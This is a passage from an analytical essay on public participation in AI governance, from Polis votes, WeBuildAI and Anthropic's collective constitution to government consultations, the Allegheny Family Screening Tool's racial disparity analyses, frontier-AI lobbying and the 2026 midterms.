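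In Taiwan, the vTaiwan community held an online vote on AI regulation and used the results to help guide a workshop. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that 104 people had voted through Polis by 17 December 2024, and that 44 people attended the workshop in Taipei three days later. Polis divided the voters into five groups of about 21 people each. Only three of the 114 conversations in Gelauff's count had that many groups, and with so few people in each, a handful of different votes might have changed the groups.

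More recent exercises have tended to be broad or local. The Collective Intelligence Project has repeatedly run Global Dialogues, in which people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and vote on one another's answers. The Montréal researchers mentioned earlier for their work with community groups held small discussions on how to judge whether a street is inclusive, so that a program could rate other streets.

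### Letting stakeholders' models vote

The exercise that gave participants the most direct control dealt with a much smaller decision: how a Pittsburgh charity should distribute donated food. The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects surplus food from shops and restaurants, and volunteers drive it to organisations that feed people. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but poorer neighbourhoods farther away may then get less, so choosing who receives it is a question of algorithmic fairness.

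In "WeBuildAI" (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues describe how they let a food charity's donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations design its rule for allocating donations. The researchers showed each participant pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, poverty and how recently they had received food, and asked which should get the donation. A program used the answers to build a model of each participant's priorities. Participants could check and correct the model, or write their own rules instead.

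When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the program combines the rankings using a points system called the Borda count. With three organisations, for example, each model gives two points to the one it ranks first, one to the second and none to the third.

| | Nearby pantry | Church kitchen | Distant shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
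| Recipient's model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member's model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The church kitchen wins because no model ranks it last, even though only one ranks it first. In the real system, some groups' votes counted for more than others', and participants helped set the weights. The program gave its ranking to the charity's dispatchers as a recommendation.

In Anthropic's method, Huang and colleagues dropped the statements on which the two groups disagreed. Lee and colleagues could not do that because every donation has to go somewhere, so they needed a rule for deciding when people want different things. A county choosing a fairness measure for its bail score needs such a rule too.

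Lee and colleagues found that the resulting program distributed food more fairly than the charity's staff had, and that taking part made people more aware of how algorithms work and exposed inconsistencies in how the staff had been deciding. Birhane and colleagues mention the service in *Power to the People?* as a case where participation was instrumental in building an algorithm. *The Right to AI* cites the project as evidence that people trust a system more readily when they understand how and why it uses certain data. The paper also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing, but the participants in Pittsburgh could see the effect of their answers.

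It is unclear how widely the method could be used. The charity had a few kinds of stakeholder, a short list of relevant facts and a decision that recurred many times. By contrast, there can be no record of similar choices for deciding whether to release the first AI system able to improve itself.

### Time, money and missing people

Online voting takes much less of the public's time than meeting in person. The median Polis conversation in Gelauff's study had 332 participants, and a typical first visit lasted about four minutes. Few people returned, so at that rate the participants spent about 22 hours in total. If the 60 Belgians worked seven hours a day for six days, they spent about 2,500 hours, more than a hundred times as much. Their meetings also required travel, hotels and staff.

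Anthropic needed more resources to train the models than to collect the votes. Its researchers used small models to save computing power, and doubted that they could have trained them without constant help from the inventors of Constitutional AI. A community group would find training its own model on its own rules much harder than collecting the votes.

Deliberations that give each person more time usually include fewer people, and a group of 11 or 60 cannot reflect every part of a population. A large sample does not solve this problem if the organisers recruit it badly.

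| Exercise | How people joined | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Survey panel, with a filter | People unfamiliar with AI; everyone outside the United States |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | Samples in four countries | The rest of the world, including all of Asia and Africa |
| People's Panel, 2023 | Recruited for diversity | Most viewpoints, with only eleven seats |
| Belgium, 2024 | By lot | People unable to give up three weekends |
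| vTaiwan, 2024 | Invited themselves | People with no prior interest in AI regulation |
| Pittsburgh, 2019 | Through their role in the service | Most of those who eat the food, for whom organisations spoke |

Austria's national climate assembly of 2022 combined in-depth discussion with broad participation. It met over six weekends and drew ideas from five online Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people. The same arrangement could work for AI, with a panel using the online vote to see which opinions are missing among its members.

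### Whether discussion changed minds

We cannot tell from Anthropic's exercise whether anyone changed their mind, because people voted only once on each statement. Votes on the median statement were about as lopsided as seven to one, but Huang and colleagues are too hopeful when they suggest that public participation in AI might "transcend partisan divides". In Gelauff's conversations, which covered all kinds of subjects, 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement. People readily endorse a general statement such as "AI should be respectful", but they start to disagree when a respectful answer would be misleading.

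The before-and-after questionnaires used by Stanford and vTaiwan are better suited to the question, though the usual summary, the average change in opinion, can mislead. If ten people in a workshop become one point more favourable to a law and ten become one point less favourable, the average change is zero, although everyone has changed their opinion and the group is more divided than before. Yang and Bachmann therefore measure both the average change and the share of answers that match the majority's.

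In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani had 28 Montréal residents rate and rank pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not remove their disagreements. Across the Montréal studies, people agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. If this holds for AI, a panel might agree on whether an explanation is clear long before it agrees on whether a bail score is fair.

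### Who sets the question

Critics often say that the sponsors of these exercises limit the possible answers by choosing the question, and they are largely right. Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", OpenAI asked about its Model Spec and Meta asked about chatbots. None of them asked whether the company should train a more capable model, how much risk of losing control would be acceptable or who should be able to stop a release. Long-term risk was therefore hardly on the agenda. The closest Anthropic's participants came to it was a principle, apparently borrowed from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that a chatbot should not injure people or allow them to come to harm. The British and Belgian panels could discuss a wider range of questions, but they had no power over any company.

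Sponsors can also influence the result in less visible ways. Gelauff found that organisers typically wrote 23 statements before a Polis conversation opened, and that participants never learned whether moderators had accepted their statements. Moderators rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. Software developers have influence too. Polis is designed to give some statements priority over others, but a programming error stopped it from doing so for 16 months until July 2026.

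The organisers have several replies. Anthropic published its data, its code and a long list of its judgement calls, including some it regretted, and said that "reasonable people can disagree" with those calls. It left moderation to the Collective Intelligence Project. Huang and colleagues argue that the 21 example statements made little difference because participants wrote hundreds more. Participants could also write their own rules, unlike respondents to an opinion poll.

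These replies deal well with the suspicion that Anthropic rigged the vote but not with the choice of subject, as Huang and colleagues partly concede. They write that their method does not cover decisions about how a company is organised and governed, and could do harm by distracting people from the need for public input on those decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a larger claim for such work, presenting public feedback as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves, but a survey about a model's answers can contribute to that only if the company acts on the results.

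Companies can reasonably begin with chatbots, because people can judge an answer from their own experience and a developer can implement a rule within months. But the same methods can be used on other subjects. The Belgian panel spent three weekends on AI in general, and a similar group could spend as long on when a company should halt training. For its conclusions to matter, the company would have to promise beforehand to follow them or to publish its reasons for refusing.

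## Whom governments hear when they make AI policy

Governments also ask for views on AI, and unlike companies they can turn the answers into law. Official records show whom they invited, who replied and sometimes what officials did afterwards. The records are weaker evidence of who influenced policy, because a minister may listen to someone and change nothing, or announce a measure that the department had already planned.

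### From notice to final rule

Congress established the American procedure for consultation in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It would apply, for example, if a federal agency wanted to require landlords' tenant-screening software to pass a bias test.

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. Anyone may comment before a deadline, usually through the website Regulations.gov.
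3. Staff sort the comments by the points they raise. The agency must answer the significant ones, but it does not count comments as votes.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation. People whom the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary.

The threat of a lawsuit gives officials a reason to take comments seriously, though mainly comments from people who can afford a lawyer. In many AI consultations, the government asks for views before it has proposed any rule, so officials face no such threat.

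*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three government consultations on AI. Australia's industry department asked how to support responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft roadmap for ethical AI. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models that anyone can download.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
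|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 20 February–27 March 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 published | 73 | 326 |
| Individuals | 161 | 1 | 241 |
| Companies and trade associations | 136 | 18 | 39 |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 42 | 25 |
| Non-profit groups | 65 | 3 | 17 |
| Others, including government | 19 | 9 | 4 |

The breakdown for Australia covers only published submissions. People responding in Colombia gave their sector of work on a form, so a professor who wrote on their own behalf would probably count under universities there and as an individual in the other two countries.

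Aaronson and Moreno stress that far less than 1% of each population replied. But replies from 1% of Americans would number over three million, more than any agency could read, and the respondents would still be self-selected. It matters more whether officials heard the relevant arguments and did anything with them.

Colombia did worst on both counts. The ministry gave people nine days to comment and did not announce the consultation on social media until the fourth. One respondent had trouble finding the draft. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions, but the roadmap does not identify any resulting changes.

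In its consultation, the NTIA asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It publicised the consultation mainly through speeches at Washington think tanks. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that it heard from insiders. That is hard to confirm, because three-quarters of the comments came from individuals and a third of those individuals were anonymous. The agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech six days before comments closed that it had "listened to concerns". The agency's report in July did not show how the comments had influenced it.

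Australia made more effort, holding 11 roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 places taken in all, but it did not publish the attendees' names. During the consultation, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. In January 2024 the government published a response that matched concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards. It answered points from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous member of the public.

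Aaronson and Moreno still do not call any of the three governments responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, where officials publicly linked particular comments to particular actions, as Mushkani's participation ledger would require. We cannot tell from the record whether they would have set up the expert group without the comments.

### A score for families in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, consulted people about an algorithm that assesses families, and the consultation is unusually well documented. When someone phones the county to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether to recommend an investigation. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the tool affects decisions only on other reports, such as those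 about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) and the audit described below explain how the current version works:

1. The program collects the county's records on the household. They cover earlier reports to child welfare, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and stays in the county jail, among other things.
2. For each child, a statistical model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years.
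3. The program converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20. Each score corresponds to 5% of the records on which the developers tested the model.
4. The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on its highest score. If that score is 18 or more and a child is under 16, the program labels the report high-risk and selects an investigation by default. If no score is above 12 and every child is at least seven, it selects no investigation.

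Supervisors can override both defaults. Investigators never see the score, so it affects whether the county looks into a family but not what the investigator concludes.

The county adopted the tool because screeners had too many records to search and made inconsistent decisions. Before 2016, they sent investigators to 48% of the families whom the model would have put at lowest risk, and only 1% of those cases led to a child's removal within two years. They also dismissed about a quarter of the reports that the model would have rated most serious. As with bail, both kinds of error do harm, because an investigation can traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong and a dismissed report can leave a child in danger.

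### Whom the county asked

Few governments buying software seek as much outside advice and review as Allegheny County did. The county's Department of Human Services describes six meetings about the project in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Three early ones were for outside organisations and funders. The other three were open community meetings, to which the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The county also asked two ethicists to review the design, and it spent about a third of the $1.2 million development cost on outside evaluations, which it published.

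Hornby Zeller Associates, a consulting firm and one of the evaluators, describes the meetings in *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). Advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and consumer groups attended, and generally found the presentations encouraging and informative. A family court judge told the firm that she could not assess the algorithm herself but had confidence in the people who presented it. Another participant pointed out that the presentation had not changed in two years.

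Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, read eight official documents about the tool and found no mention of a family taking part as a family. They argue that the county let professional organisations stand in for the people whose records it was using. The consumer groups weaken this criticism slightly, since "consumers" in American social services usually means people who use the services. But the evaluators do not record whether any members of these groups had faced an investigation, or what they said.

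Pandey and Saxena also say the meetings were largely about whether the tool would collect new data. Hornby Zeller Associates report that participants discussed racial and economic disparities too. Presenters replied that the tool should make decisions more consistent and leave less room for screeners' biases. The county left race out of the model because including it did not make predictions more accurate, though it acknowledges that criminal history and other inputs correlate with race.

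The project's premise was harder to question. In 2014 the county had invited bids to build predictive tools, and its evaluators describe the community meetings as a way to inform people of its decision. Pandey and Saxena argue that nobody had an official chance to ask whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child. For example, a parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme leaves a record that the model can use, while one who pays a private clinic may not.

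The ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, approved the tool. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the county endorsed their view that not using the most accurate way to predict risk would be ethically questionable. This is a good reason to prefer a more accurate prediction, but it does not show that the tool should predict removal. If courts remove children from poor families too readily, a model that predicts removals accurately will reproduce that mistake. The county replies that judges order removals after hearing lawyers for every side, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the child welfare agency.

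Researchers later spoke with some of the people who may not have been heard at the official meetings. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), they held seven group discussions with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants wanted families to help decide how predictive tools are made and used, and wanted any model to include data on agencies and caseworkers as well as on parents. Some would rather have given the money to families than spent it on the tools.

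The county responded that these concerns "did not appear justified", because nobody had shown participants the evidence that such tools reduce racial gaps, and because some of their complaints were about child welfare in general. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing, since someone who thinks an agency investigates poor families too aggressively has good reason not to want a tool that helps it choose which families to investigate.

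### Twenty points, or nine, or seven

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere reported in 2022 that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. That gap of 20 percentage points fell to nine when screeners used the tool. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

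| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Screeners with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Algorithm alone, new data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool, new data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool, new data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The algorithm has never made these decisions alone. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated every child whom the algorithm rated high-risk. In the new data, the county would have investigated many more children of both races under this policy than it did with screeners, so the gap might have been different with a stricter cut-off. The finding is still a serious warning to any county thinking of replacing its screeners to save money.

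The last two rows of the table suggest that the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 with it, so they do not show that the tool made the county's decisions less equal. Screeners seem to have kept the algorithm from widening the gap, mostly by overruling it. The algorithm had looked better than the screeners at predicting removals, but with the new data it looked slightly worse, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate.

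The county argues that the tool has made screening fairer, and cites three studies that compare decisions with and without such a tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) is the latest version of one of them. It also tracks reports that the tool did not affect, to account for other changes over the period. In the earlier version that the county summarises, the racial gap in investigations among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan helped build the tool, which is a reason for others to repeat the analysis.

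A Stanford University team under contract to the county found a smaller effect. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the investigation gap fell by 32%, but the county does not mark this result as statistically significant. The third study has the best design because it was a randomised trial of a similar tool, held in Larimer County, Colorado, where the investigation gap fell by half. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that the tool reduced disparities among children with low scores.

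The critics and the county can therefore both be right, because a model may be less even-handed than the screeners and still help them if they use it to check their first impressions and ignore it when it seems wrong.

A smaller gap does not necessarily help Black families, though. In Allegheny County, screeners investigated a larger share of the highest-risk reports after the county began using the tool. If the overall rate rose while the gap shrank, the rate for white children must have risen, so at least some of the narrowing came from investigating more white families.

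### Choices that nobody put to a meeting

The ACLU, one of the organisations the county had invited, later obtained the model's data and audited it. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats several technical decisions as policy decisions. For example, the developers had described the threshold for including a piece of information in the first version as "rather arbitrary", but where they set it could determine whether a family's history of mental illness or welfare benefits counted.

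Another choice was to judge a household by its highest score. The ACLU imagines a report about a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings are a 10-year-old with a score of 10 and a 15-year-old with a score of 18. The county would label the report high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score. Under this rule, 33% of Black households are labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households.

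The rule also affects large families more. In the test data, 15% of children have scores of 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a household with three children would have a 39% chance of at least one such score (1 − 0.85³). If siblings always had the same score, the chance would stay at 15%. The actual chance must be between these figures, because siblings share a home and many of the same records.

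The county has a reason for its rule, since its staff had to assess every child in a home even before the tool existed. But parents could have debated, without any statistics, whether a teenager's record should lead an investigator to visit a younger child. The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none by the time it published.

The county still uses the tool, and several others, including Los Angeles County, have adopted similar ones.

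### When officials have to ask first

Pandey and Saxena compare Allegheny with two cities where residents objected to police surveillance. Detroit police signed a contract for face recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents testified for years, but in September 2020 the council voted to continue the contract. A 2021 ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before the city acquires new surveillance technology, but the police can bypass it in emergencies that they define themselves.

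In Oakland, California, the city council must consider the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission before approving surveillance technology. It must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties will be protected. This gives residents a formal role before the city buys anything, though the council makes the final decision. The law is weaker in practice because the commission has nine volunteers and no full-time staff. A lawsuit also accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested.

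One participant in the Pittsburgh discussions wanted strict guidelines on how agencies may use tools like Allegheny County's, and *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* suggests legislation like Oakland's as one way to provide them. Such a law would have forced elected representatives to defend the idea of the tool before the county spent over a million dollars on it, though it would not have determined whether the county should adopt it.

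### Who is in the room for frontier AI

Outsiders who want to influence policy on the most advanced AI models have to try in Brussels, Washington and a series of international meetings, because no county board can approve or reject the models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the process, and 13 independent experts led the drafting. The companies that make the models also had separate workshops with those experts. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave the companies privileged access. The European Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code applies mainly to those companies.

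The final code of July 2025 requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also included large-scale discrimination on the main list, but the final version places it among the other risks that companies should consider. Someone who works on AI fairness could reasonably see this as a defeat, though the code is not the EU's main protection against discrimination, since the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing.

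The guest lists of the international AI summits have been equally contentious. Before the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told the British prime minister in a letter that the event was a "missed opportunity" and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The government replied that the guests would include civil society as well as governments, academics and companies. Critics from AI ethics had some presence through the AI Now Institute, and the Future of Life Institute also attended.

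France gave jobs and the public interest a larger place at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity because he wanted more attention to the risks of advanced AI. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. None of these summits could bind a company or a government, so attending gave guests little beyond a chance to persuade officials.

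To limit any one group's influence, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel in August 2025 with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two of them from the same country or institution. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to governments and other interested parties, with meetings set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can report on evidence but not recommend particular policies. This may protect its independence, but it also gives more influence to whoever advises governments on what to do.

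China has contact with foreign experts partly through the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, helped lead the group behind its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The other contributors include Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, Chinese state bodies, universities, and the French safety organisation SaferAI. The paper sorts AI's dangers into five broad areas. One is catastrophic and existential risk, but discrimination has no area of its own. Nearly all the writers are from Chinese institutions. The list of contributors includes everyone who supplied text or comments, so it does not show whose advice the writers accepted.

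### Hearings and lobbyists

In the United States, companies had an early advantage in hearings and lobbying. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the three witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, an IBM executive and the AI critic Gary Marcus. That September, Senate leaders invited the heads of several large technology companies to a private forum, along with trade union and civil rights leaders. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to holding it in private. Journalists could report who attended, but the public could not compare what senators heard with what they later proposed.

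Lobbying registers cover much more activity but show less about its aims. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023. A bank that wants permission to use AI in lending and a charity that wants to stop it would each count once, and both may list AI among a dozen other subjects.

### What local officials think

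Local politicians are easier to survey than ministers, and they make decisions like Allegheny County's. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, with ChatGPT's release in between. They drew both samples at random from a list of officials in counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents.

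| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Most officials wanted protections that both AI ethics and AI safety researchers could support. Across the two surveys, 72% favoured rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, 55% wanted stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions, and 52% wanted audits of hiring software for bias. Public support for regulation is at least as broad, so officials do not seem to be resisting their voters.

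They were less sure of their own competence. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. More than half thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which already looked doubtful in 2023, when counties were buying screening tools and police departments had face recognition. An official who feels poorly informed may, like the family court judge in Pittsburgh, rely heavily on whoever offers to explain the technology, which will often be the company selling it.

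The respondents were also unlike many of the people whom automated decisions affect. Hatz and colleagues report that 87% of those who gave their race were white and 72% of those who gave their gender were men. Most of those who gave their age were born before 1961. These demographics probably reflect who holds local office more than a fault in the survey.

These results predate the federal and state disputes over AI since 2023, and they don't directly cover members of Congress, who have larger staffs and meet far more lobbyists.

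### AI in the 2026 midterms

By the November 2026 congressional elections, AI companies and their critics were paying for campaigns as well as lobbying. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

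In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Those themes did not include bias in automated decisions or loss of control over AI. Voters seem to have heard mostly about harms they could see in their own homes.

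In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI did not appear to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits Navigator Research's October poll, in which far more people gave priority to the cost of living than to AI. Transformer also thought that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. Transformer's main funder supports AI safety work, so it is not a neutral judge, but measuring success is a more serious problem. If a group backs 20 candidates and 18 of them would have won anyway, those 18 victories don't show that its money mattered. In a year when one party does very well, any group that mostly backed that party will look effective.

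A campaign group can also influence politicians without changing any election result. A senator who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising may abandon a bill, and election results would not show this. To detect such effects, researchers would have to compare what similar politicians said and proposed before and after the groups began spending in their states.

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs in the new Congress will choose most of the witnesses at hearings. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer expects strong AI legislation to be much more likely in the new Congress, though President Trump would still have to sign it.
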